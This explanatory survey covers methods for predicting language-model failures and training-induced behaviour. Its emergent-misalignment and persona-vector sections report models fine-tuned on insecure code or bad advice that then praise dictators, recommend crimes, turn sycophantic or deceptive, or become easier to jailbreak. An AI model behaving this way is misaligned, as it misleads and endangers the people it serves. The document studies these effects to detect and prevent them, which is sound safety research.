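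Even small trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models that still lack full explanations, though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters. For a model that chooses among ten numbers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. The center therefore judges an estimate by how close it comes to the model's true accuracy, given the amount of computation used to make it.

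Reading the weights may not be enough, even with better methods. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights hid a harmful mechanism this way, no practical method could find it from the finished model alone. The center proposes to solve this by following the model throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms.

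## Predicting failures on new combinations of concepts

A developer who has time to test only a few hundred out of thousands of combinations needs a ranking that puts the likely failures first, which a bound on the failure rate doesn't provide. Lu and colleagues call this task Adversarial Concept Search, and require the ranking to be made before anyone runs the model on the combinations. Their method measures how much the directions for the separate concepts overlap, and predicts more failures where they overlap more.

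### From overlap to a ranking

Lu and colleagues' method depends on the assumption that real activations are noisy. In superposition, where features have overlapping directions, a network can in theory recover a few active features exactly if there is no noise. Noise makes recovery less accurate, especially when the directions are close together. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of two directions of length 1, and noise then moves it by 0.1. If the directions are at right angles, the noise can change the strength recovered for either feature by at most 0.1. If they are only 10 degrees apart, the recovered strength can change by up to 0.58.

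The researchers first estimate a direction for each atomic concept, meaning a concept treated as a single part of the combination. They run the model on text that contains the concept and record the activation at one layer. Depending on the task, they use a single activation, an average over many contexts, or a set of directions along which the activations vary most. They don't use an SAE because it would add assumptions.

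Next they remove background clusters. Prompts of the same type have similar activations because they share a format and a subject, and this similarity can outweigh the one that matters. Suppose the activations for two questions are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 reflects only the type of prompt. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Subtracting the average for that type of prompt, (3, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

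The researchers then calculate a score called compositional interference (CI) for each combination:

CI = the largest value, over all directions i, of (sum over j ≠ i of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|) ÷ n

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the directions that the combination needs, and n is how many there are. For a hypothetical command, "jump left twice", suppose the cosine similarities are 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 between "left" and "twice":

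| Direction | Sum of overlaps with the other two | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| jump | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.10 |
| left | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.23 |
| twice | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.27 |

The CI is 0.27, the largest of the three. A command with a CI of 0.10 would rank as less likely to fail. With only two directions, the CI is half the magnitude of their cosine similarity.

A thousand facts and ten languages make 10,000 combinations, but the ranking requires only the thousand facts in English and some ordinary text in each language, because these parts are reused across combinations. A developer could then pay to translate only the facts that look hardest.

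### Commands in an artificial language

Lu and colleagues first tried the method on SCAN, an artificial language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A SCAN command combines actions such as "jump" and "walk" with modifiers such as "left" and "twice", and the model has to write out the resulting sequence of actions. They trained small transformers, with activations of 8 to 64 numbers, on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, then tested the models on new commands.

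They judged the rankings by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of true failures among the top-ranked commands, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking scores the same as the overall failure rate.

| Numbers per activation | Share of commands in training | Failure rate | PR-AUC of the CI ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
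| 64 | 4% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The ranking beat chance in all 11 settings with enough successes and failures to measure it reliably. It generally still worked among commands with the same number of concepts, so it was not just picking out long commands. It worked less well for commands with only two concepts. Many of the model's failures on those commands looked like confusion about one modifier, such as answering "jump twice" with three jumps, rather than interference between several concepts.

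The researchers also tested whether the ranking depends on the particular model. They trained models of the same size on the same commands, changing only the random seed, and kept 75 of them. For each model, they compared its own CI ranking with the rankings from the other 74. If the rankings were interchangeable, a model's own would come 38th on average, counting up from the worst. It came 42nd, which means it beat another model's ranking only about 55% of the time. A model's own geometry therefore helps somewhat, but most of the ranking's success seems to come from what models with the same training data have in common.

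### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question requires two steps, such as finding the author of *1984* and then that author's birth year. Most of the questions came from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which also includes tasks such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish. Lu and colleagues took one direction from the first step alone ("author of 1984") and one from the second step alone ("birth year of George Orwell"). They kept only the cases where Llama-3.2-3B answered both steps correctly when asked separately.

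Even so, the model failed 78% of the combined questions. The CI ranking had a PR-AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.784 for a random ranking. When the researchers sorted the questions into bins by CI, the correlation between CI and accuracy was −0.855. (An appendix gives 0.885, with the sign reversed because the bins run from high CI to low.)

This correlation overstates how precise the prediction is. For individual questions, the correlation between CI and a correct answer was only −0.210. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between questions. Suppose ten equal bins have accuracies of 8%, 11%, 14% and so on up to 35%. The correlation across bins would be perfect, but the correlation across single questions would be only about 0.21, so a question's bin would be little help in predicting whether the model will get it right. CI is therefore useful for choosing a harder set of questions,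 but poor at predicting whether the model will get any one question right.

The result also depends on removing the background clusters. Without that step, the correlation for individual questions changed sign, to +0.178, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. Within each type of question, more overlap still went with more failures. But types with more overlap could also have higher accuracy, which hid the pattern when the researchers pooled the types, an example of Simpson's paradox. They found the clusters by looking at plots of the activations in the main experiments and used an automatic method for other models.

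The ranking also beat chance on OLMo-7B (0.836 against 0.786) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.699 against 0.603), but in both models the questions with the highest CI were not the hardest.

### Facts recalled in other languages

The second task was to recall, in another language, a fact the model knows in English. Lu and colleagues took each language's directions from 1,200 passages of web text and each fact's direction from the English question. Each ranking covers only one language, so the method can't score well just by predicting that the model will do worse in Korean than in Dutch.

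| Language | Failure rate | PR-AUC of the CI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Spanish | 0.326 | 0.509 |
| Japanese | 0.610 | 0.697 |
| Chinese | 0.587 | 0.650 |
| Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 |

With Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking beat chance in all ten languages tested. Two other models gave similar results in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were Japanese on Llama-2-7B, where the improvement was not statistically significant, and Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, where the ranking did worse than chance. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese text, so Lu and colleagues suggest that it may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese. If so, the overlap between an English fact and the Chinese directions would not matter.

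They also tried to predict the average difficulty of whole topics, such as national capitals in Japanese. These predictions would be more useful for planning a test, but they were less reliable. On held-out facts, the correlation between CI and accuracy was significantly negative in five of the ten languages, close to zero in Russian and Chinese, and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

When a concept has several directions, CI can differ even when the total overlap is the same. Suppose a language has four directions at right angles to one another, and a fact's direction lies entirely within the space they span, so the fact overlaps completely with the language. If the fact points along one of the four directions, CI is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. If it points equally towards all four, each cosine is 0.5 and CI is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

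### What "without seeing inputs" means

The conference version of this work, *Lossy Superposition*, is subtitled "Predicting Compositional Errors Without Seeing Inputs". The subtitle is accurate for each combination in the ranking, since its score uses only activations from the separate parts, but the method as a whole uses some combined inputs. Lu and colleagues chose the layer to measure that gave the best predictions on a validation set of 10% of the examples, which required the model's answers to those examples. For other languages, they also used a validation set to decide how many directions should represent a language.

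They evaluated the ranking on examples they hadn't used to make these choices, so the choices don't invalidate the results. But for a new task, a developer would first have to write, run and mark some combined questions, or assume that a layer that worked for another task will work for this one. The best layer was usually near the middle of the model (13 of 27 for two-hop questions and a median of 12 of 27 for other languages), so the middle would be a reasonable first guess.

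The parts also have to be specific. The second step in the example is "birth year of George Orwell", so whoever prepares it must already know who wrote *1984*. And restricting the results to facts that the model knows requires testing it on every part separately, though this takes far less compute than testing every combination.

The evidence is all correlational. Nobody has moved two concepts closer together inside a language model, kept everything else fixed, and observed more failures. On SCAN, training on fewer commands changed both the geometry and the accuracy, but neither change necessarily caused the other. Concepts might overlap when their combination is hard for some other reason, such as poor coverage in training. On SCAN, though, overlap usually predicted failures better than counts of how often the concepts occurred, alone or together.

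### When overlap is harmless or helpful

Shi and colleagues give a simple case in which the harm from the same overlap depends on the readout. A network stores d features in m dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, and a linear readout estimates them. If the readout uses each feature's own direction, its error is d/m times the smallest possible error, or ten times for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The overlap is the same for this readout and the one with the smallest error, so CI could not distinguish them.

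Overlap can even make features easier to recover if they usually occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference. Suppose the directions for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the two features always have the same strength, s. Reading along A's direction gives s + 0.5s = 1.5s, because the overlap with B strengthens the signal. This is proportional to the correct value, s, so a later layer only has to rescale it.

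The same arrangement gives a wrong answer when B appears without A, because the reading is 0.5s instead of zero. Whether overlap is harmful can therefore depend on how common the combination is, which the angle doesn't show. CI also ignores the sign of the cosine, so it doesn't distinguish directions that point the same way from those that point opposite ways. Lu and colleagues suggest that constructive interference may be why the highest-CI questions were not the hardest for OLMo and Qwen.

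### Why a model that knows both facts can fail to combine them

Research on two-hop questions has found causes of failure, including timing, that may have little to do with overlap. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a model's lower layers find the answer to the first hop, known as the bridge entity, and its upper layers use it to answer the second. If the bridge entity appears too late, the remaining layers may not hold the knowledge needed for the second hop. To test this, the researchers copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to look up the second fact. This often corrected the answer.

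*CaKE* (2025) found the same problem in Llama 3. When the model answered incorrectly, the bridge entity typically appeared only at layer 21. In other cases, it arrived but was too weak to be useful. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the timing explanation. It argues that the model fails because it recalls the knowledge for the later hop too weakly, and that copying activations back helps by strengthening that recall. Interference could contribute to a weak signal, but a CI score wouldn't show whether a failure came from interference, timing or weak recall.

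The history of a fact in training can matter more than anything visible in the fact itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. It saw every fact on its own, but saw only some of them combined in two-hop questions. They then tested it on new combinations:

| | Second fact had appeared in two-hop training | Second fact had appeared only on its own |
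|---|---|---|
| **First fact had appeared in two-hop training** | Eventually perfect | Near chance |
| **First fact had appeared only on its own** | Improved later in training | Near chance |

When the model answers a single question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, starting from an internal representation of the bridge entity. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second hop in training. Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that a linear function could predict the model's final activation from layer 5 almost perfectly for single questions, but much less accurately for two-hop questions.

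The lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly even in the failed combinations. Training the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal representations greatly improved the results. So did a looped design that runs the same layers twice, which lets the second pass reuse the lookup that works in the first.

This is a serious problem for predicting combinations from their parts. Two facts can look equally well learned when tested separately, even though the model can use only one as a second hop. Restricting a test to facts the model knows doesn't remove this difference. Lu and colleagues did not test whether CI detects it.

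*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found something similar in larger models. After further training on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' explanation would fit if the real fact came second, since ordinary text may already have given the models practice using it as a second step.

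A model may also answer without combining the parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity, the answer to the intermediate step, in the activations of Llama 3 (3B) when it answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish word for an antonym, the English antonym almost always appeared first. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared first, so the model seems to go straight from film to year. The route it took was only weakly related to its accuracy on the task (r² = 0.22). If a model uses the direct route, there's no obvious reason for the overlap between two separate steps to predict its errors.

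Models can also fail at either of two stages when recalling a fact in a language other than English. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that they usually retrieve the fact in English and then translate it in later layers. They sometimes fail to find the English answer, or find it but give the wrong answer in the other language. *PolyFact* (2026) likewise notes that these errors don't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge. CI gives one score for both kinds of failure, though a developer might need different training data to fix each.

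Some models fail to combine facts more often than others, and the rate also depends on whether the model can reason in writing. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the rate of failure despite correct answers to both steps fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could write out intermediate steps. In multilingual tests, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found rates of up to 18%.

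Models can struggle to combine facts without writing out steps, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on a text that gave three birth years and three statements, each saying that two people were born in the same year. Most models with up to 8 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A ranking from small models answering in one step may therefore not apply to a model that works through the question first.

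### Checking whether a known mechanism is working

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole task instead of its parts. If researchers know how a model solves a task when it succeeds, they can check whether it uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar prompt. If it doesn't, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

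The mechanism is a short list of causal variables. For example, a model can decide whether a price falls within a range by checking whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combining the two results. To find where the model stores such a variable, Huang and colleagues search for a set of directions in its activations. If they copy only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt into another, the second prompt's answer should change as if the variable itself had changed.

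Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these swaps to estimate whether the model's answer to a new prompt is correct. For example, in the task of working out who receives something, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Suppose the new prompt is about Mary and John, and the model answers "Mary", the first name. The researchers copy the variable from this prompt into several older prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If one is about Alice and Bob and the right answer is "Bob", the model should now switch to "Alice". The more often the model gives the expected answer on the older prompts after the copy, the more likely "Mary" is correct.

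This tests for a kind of interaction. If the variable has the same effect whatever else is in the activation, the swaps should work in every older prompt. An inconsistent result suggests that the new prompt did not produce the variable properly. A consistent result that contradicts the model's answer suggests that something else in the new prompt interfered later. But if the model clearly stores the wrong position and answers accordingly, every swap will agree with the answer, and the method will give a wrong answer a high score.

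Value probing requires less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activation, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence as the predicted chance that the model will answer correctly. Low confidence means the activation lies between the usual values or outside their normal range.

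Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared familiar prompts (in distribution) with prompts that had changed in a way that should not affect the answer (out of distribution). The table gives one change for each task:

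| Task | Change | Simulation, familiar | Simulation, changed | Probing, familiar | Probing, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | Chinese names | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Whether a price is in a range | Different currency | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Which country a city is in | Examples only from Suriname | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.603 | 0.652 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Extra, misleading option | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
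| Not revealing that a passage is from Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation performed well in most of these tests and did better than the other methods in 8 of 10 comparisons on changed prompts. On the city task, its score stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for examples from seven countries, even as the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. Value probing was less reliable, especially on changed prompts.

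Both methods depend on how well researchers understand the task. Scores were lower on the multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects from abstract algebra to international law, probably because the known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. Some causal variables in early layers also strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily in either case.

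The changes in these experiments also differ from the combinations that Lu and colleagues studied. The task stays the same while irrelevant details change, so a good score shows that the mechanism works in an unfamiliar setting, but not that researchers could predict what happens when two mechanisms have to work together for the first time.

### What each method needs beforehand

| | Adversarial Concept Search | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
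|---|---|---|---|
| The new prompt | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| A known mechanism | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Preparation | A direction for each part, and some marked combinations to choose a layer | Finding the variable from pairs of prompts | Finding the variable, then training a classifier |
| Model runs for each new prediction | None, once the directions exist | One for each older prompt, plus the new one | One |
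| Result | A ranking of combinations | A score for one answer | A score for one answer |

Only Adversarial Concept Search can help someone decide which prompts to write. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer first, so it predicts whether an answer is correct rather than what the model will do. That is still useful when checking the answer would be slow or expensive. Value probing can sometimes work from the prompt alone, before the model answers. Counterfactual simulation takes more computation as the number of older prompts grows, and Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much.

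None of the three methods describes the error. For example, a high CI for a fact in Russian doesn't indicate what the model will say instead of the right answer. The Harry Potter task is an exception because all that counts is whether the model reveals the source of the passage, so predicting a failure also predicts the behaviour.

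## Predicting behaviour that appears through training

The methods described so far predict what a finished model will do. A developer may also want to know how a model will behave after training that hasn't started yet. Many studies explain a change that researchers had already seen. Fewer predict a change in advance, and some of those can predict the rest of the model's behaviour only after the training has happened.

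### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects other than code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

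Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind the change. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen, and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They then picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

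The strongest feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Many of the other nine features represented sarcasm.

This suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. A model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character. The model then behaves badly on other subjects too.

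The researchers found this explanation afterwards, using prompts already known to produce the misbehaviour. But the toxic persona feature was already much more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and their ordinary test still gave a misalignment score of 0%. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity was therefore an early sign of what training on a larger share would do, though measuring it still meant training a model on the smaller share.

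No single feature accounted for the whole change. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and none matched the mix produced by any one feature. The researchers say they have a limited understanding of how these features interact to produce behaviour.

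*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. About 30 features per model were chosen by their descriptions, and about a fifth of these could cause misalignment. The strongest raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. However, how much a feature grew during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model, so the features that changed most are only candidates to test.

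It is also hard to predict which models will become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Yet Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four much smaller models on harmful advice, and all four became misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the problem.

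### Persona vectors

Researchers at Anthropic introduced a method in 2025 that starts from a character trait instead of an observed failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes how to extract a direction for the trait, called a persona vector:

1. Name and describe a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much.
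2. Have a language model write pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it.
3. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of instruction, and average its activations over each answer.
4. Subtract the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.
5. Repeat this at different layers and keep the vector that steers the model most strongly.

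Developers can then use the vector, v, to screen training data. They measure how far the activations for the training answers differ from the model's usual activations in the direction of the trait:

projection difference = (a_data − a_model) · v ÷ |v|

Here a_data is the average activation for the training answers, a_model is the average for the model's own answers, and |v| is the length of the vector. Suppose the training answers average 1.8 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 0.3. The difference of 1.5 predicts that training will make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers already averaged 1.7, the difference would be only 0.1, which predicts that training on the same data would change the model little.

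This method can make predictions before the model is trained. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. But the method covers only traits that someone has thought to name. It also scores each trait separately, so it doesn't predict how several shifts will combine.

Data can activate the relevant features without teaching the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment. They found stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning was reliable when a language model first turned the same content into questions and answers. The projection difference, a different measure, could also fail to capture the effect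 of format and phrasing.

Developers can also add the persona vector during fine-tuning, so the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on data that raised the frequency of a trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The steering only partly suppressed the trait and also changed how models responded to harmful requests, mostly for the better. The vector may capture only part of what training changes, although the researchers did not search for the best layer for one model.

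### Forecasting from the model before training

This kind of forecast is possible only if the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that some do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in the training of two open models and still steer the finished versions.

Nadaf extracted directions for reckless versus careful speakers from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. With the extracted directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical remedy.

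Nadaf then tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning from its first step. The forecast compares the direction of that step with the direction that would make the model favour misaligned answers to a given group of questions. Across 75 groups, this comparison correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preferences later moved, up to 375 steps into training.

The forecast mostly identified questions on which the model's preferences were easy to move. The first training step on ordinary chat data pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code did. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Although the first step correctly predicted movement in the preferences, it suggested the wrong order for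 how often the models would give misaligned answers.

The effects of training datasets may not be additive either. Nadaf found that training on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects caused more misalignment than merging the weight changes from separate training runs. Testing each dataset alone could therefore underestimate the effect of training on all of them together.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict the alignment score of its answers afterwards. Their predictor explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. They had to fit it to scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can help forecast results on new questions once a model is trained and partly tested, but it can't predict whether a dataset is safe to train on.

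Another approach is to imitate training by steering. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over the training examples and added that average to its activations while it answered test questions. Their datasets looked harmless but changed the model's favourite animal, place or leader. For Qwen3-14B, the rates at which it named the target were:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
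|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The third had the right direction but greatly underestimated the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of steering strengths and reported the best result, so even the successful predictions were not fixed in advance.

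The method's predictions about unsafe answers had a similar problem. It correctly predicted that training on each of the four datasets tested would increase unsafe answers, but it ranked two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of code, when the code was riskier. A single steering vector may be too simple a substitute for training, which can change how a model responds to each combination of features.

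Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used SAE features to predict what a model would learn from preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They looked for features that differed consistently between the two. The model might learn to produce any such feature more or less often, even if nobody intended it. From Dolci, a public preference dataset, they predicted problems including weaker safeguards, and the model trained on it was easier to jailbreak.

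This method gives developers a list of possible changes to inspect before training, but not the size of each change. The theory behind it also assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, so each concept adds its own term to the log-probability of an answer. If two rewarded concepts usually occur together, treating them separately could give the wrong prediction.

### Forecasting without looking inside the model

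In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted misalignment from the text of the training data. They built more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question was whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset would significantly increase a failure, such as sycophancy or deception.

Leading language models did poorly when asked directly to predict which failures training would produce, with AUC-ROC scores of 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers got better predictions by having an AI agent read the dataset and rate how strongly it encouraged each failure. A simple statistical formula then combined each rating with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it. The formula scored 0.801 on datasets and stronger models that the researchers had not used to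 fit it.

This formula makes its predictions in advance, so it is a useful comparison for methods that use features. It relied much more on whether the data encouraged bad behaviour in general than on whether it encouraged the particular failure, which fits the persona explanation. However, the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

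A more accurate forecast is possible once the model has been trained and tested on one subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed roughly a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

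probit(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If the model gives unsafe answers 50% of the time on the training subject, the formula predicts 31% on a new subject. If the first rate rises to 90%, the prediction rises to 61%.

To test this, the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the results for the fifth. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. One exception was a model with a slope of 0.16, when the others had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. For unsafe answers, the slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained, and was usually lower when they trained only the last three.

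### Skills that need several sub-skills

Developers also want to predict when a model will gain a new ability, which can happen abruptly. One possible explanation is that a complex task requires several sub-skills at once. If the sub-skills succeed independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of their success rates. With five equally reliable sub-skills:

| Success rate of each sub-skill | Success rate of the whole task |
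|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

When the success rate for each sub-skill rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the success rate for the whole task rises from 0.08 to 0.59. At a rate of 0.2 per sub-skill, a test of 100 tasks would almost certainly show no successes, so the model would seem to lack the ability.

Someone who measured the sub-skills separately could predict this jump by multiplying their success rates. Because the rates multiply, the sub-skills interact on the probability scale but not on a log scale. The prediction assumes that the sub-skills fail independently. With five sub-skills at 0.6, the true success rate on the whole task could be as high as 0.6 if they all fail on the same tasks, or zero if at least one fails on every task. With five at 0.9, it could be from 0.5 to 0.9.

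*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied this idea in diffusion models, a type of image generator, trained on a synthetic task. It gives a simple formula for the chance that a model has learned all n sub-skills by step t, if it has a chance p of learning each one at every step:

chance of having all the sub-skills = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p is 2% and n is 5, the chance of having a given sub-skill is 64% after 50 steps and 87% after 100. The chance of having all five rises from 10% to 49%. The curves from this formula looked very similar to the sudden learning in the experiments. This supports the explanation, but the match was found after the results were known. The formula also assumes that the model learns each sub-skill independently and never forgets one.

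*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that if a model is reasonably good at individual skills, a model ten times larger will be about as good at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger will be about as good at groups of four. A thousand skills make about 41 billion groups of four, so a model that is good at most of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. The theory predicts general competence but not which combinations will fail.

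### Whether the jump comes from the metric

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9. Its score would jump from 8% to 59% on a test that accepts only fully correct answers, but would rise gradually from 60% to 90% if the test gave credit for each correct digit.

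The arithmetic is the same as in the sub-skill argument. The objection shows that scores can jump suddenly without a sudden change inside the model, and it suggests that developers who want early warning should track a more gradual measure. But partial credit isn't always relevant to the risk. If a dangerous task succeeds only when all five steps are correct, the jump from 8% to 59% is a real change in what the model can do.

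Whether an emergent ability appears slowly or abruptly also depends on the definition of emergence. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) compares several definitions. One tracks the largest number of skills that a model can combine with an acceptable error rate, and this number grows slowly. Another requires the skills to be connected in a network, which can happen abruptly.

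The scoring method can't explain abrupt changes in the weights themselves. Sharkey and colleagues cite work with synthetic data in which new abilities coincided with abrupt changes in how a model's parameters were moving. They also cite a correlation between the ability to learn from examples in a prompt and the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Researchers found these links in completed training runs. Sharkey and colleagues argue that turning them into forecasts would require interpretability to describe how mechanisms change throughout training.

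A model can also have an ability without showing it. Fine-tuning can hide an ability that simple changes to the model bring back, according to research the same review cites. A forecast based on tested sub-skills could then be too low.

### Reading the shape of the loss landscape

Some researchers look for coming changes in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data. They start from a trained model and ask how many nearby settings of its parameters would do almost as well. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly these settings run out as the standard gets stricter:

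volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

This leaves out a slowly changing factor. Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ can take any value, so the settings form a strip. The same change in ε makes the strip's area only 10 times smaller, so λ is 0.5. A model with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that the data leave more of its parameters free to vary.

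The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses but different effective complexity. A change in the LLC during training could therefore indicate that a new mechanism is forming. But the LLC is a single number, so by itself it doesn't identify the mechanism or the behaviour that will follow. So far, tracking it is better described as detecting changes than predicting them.

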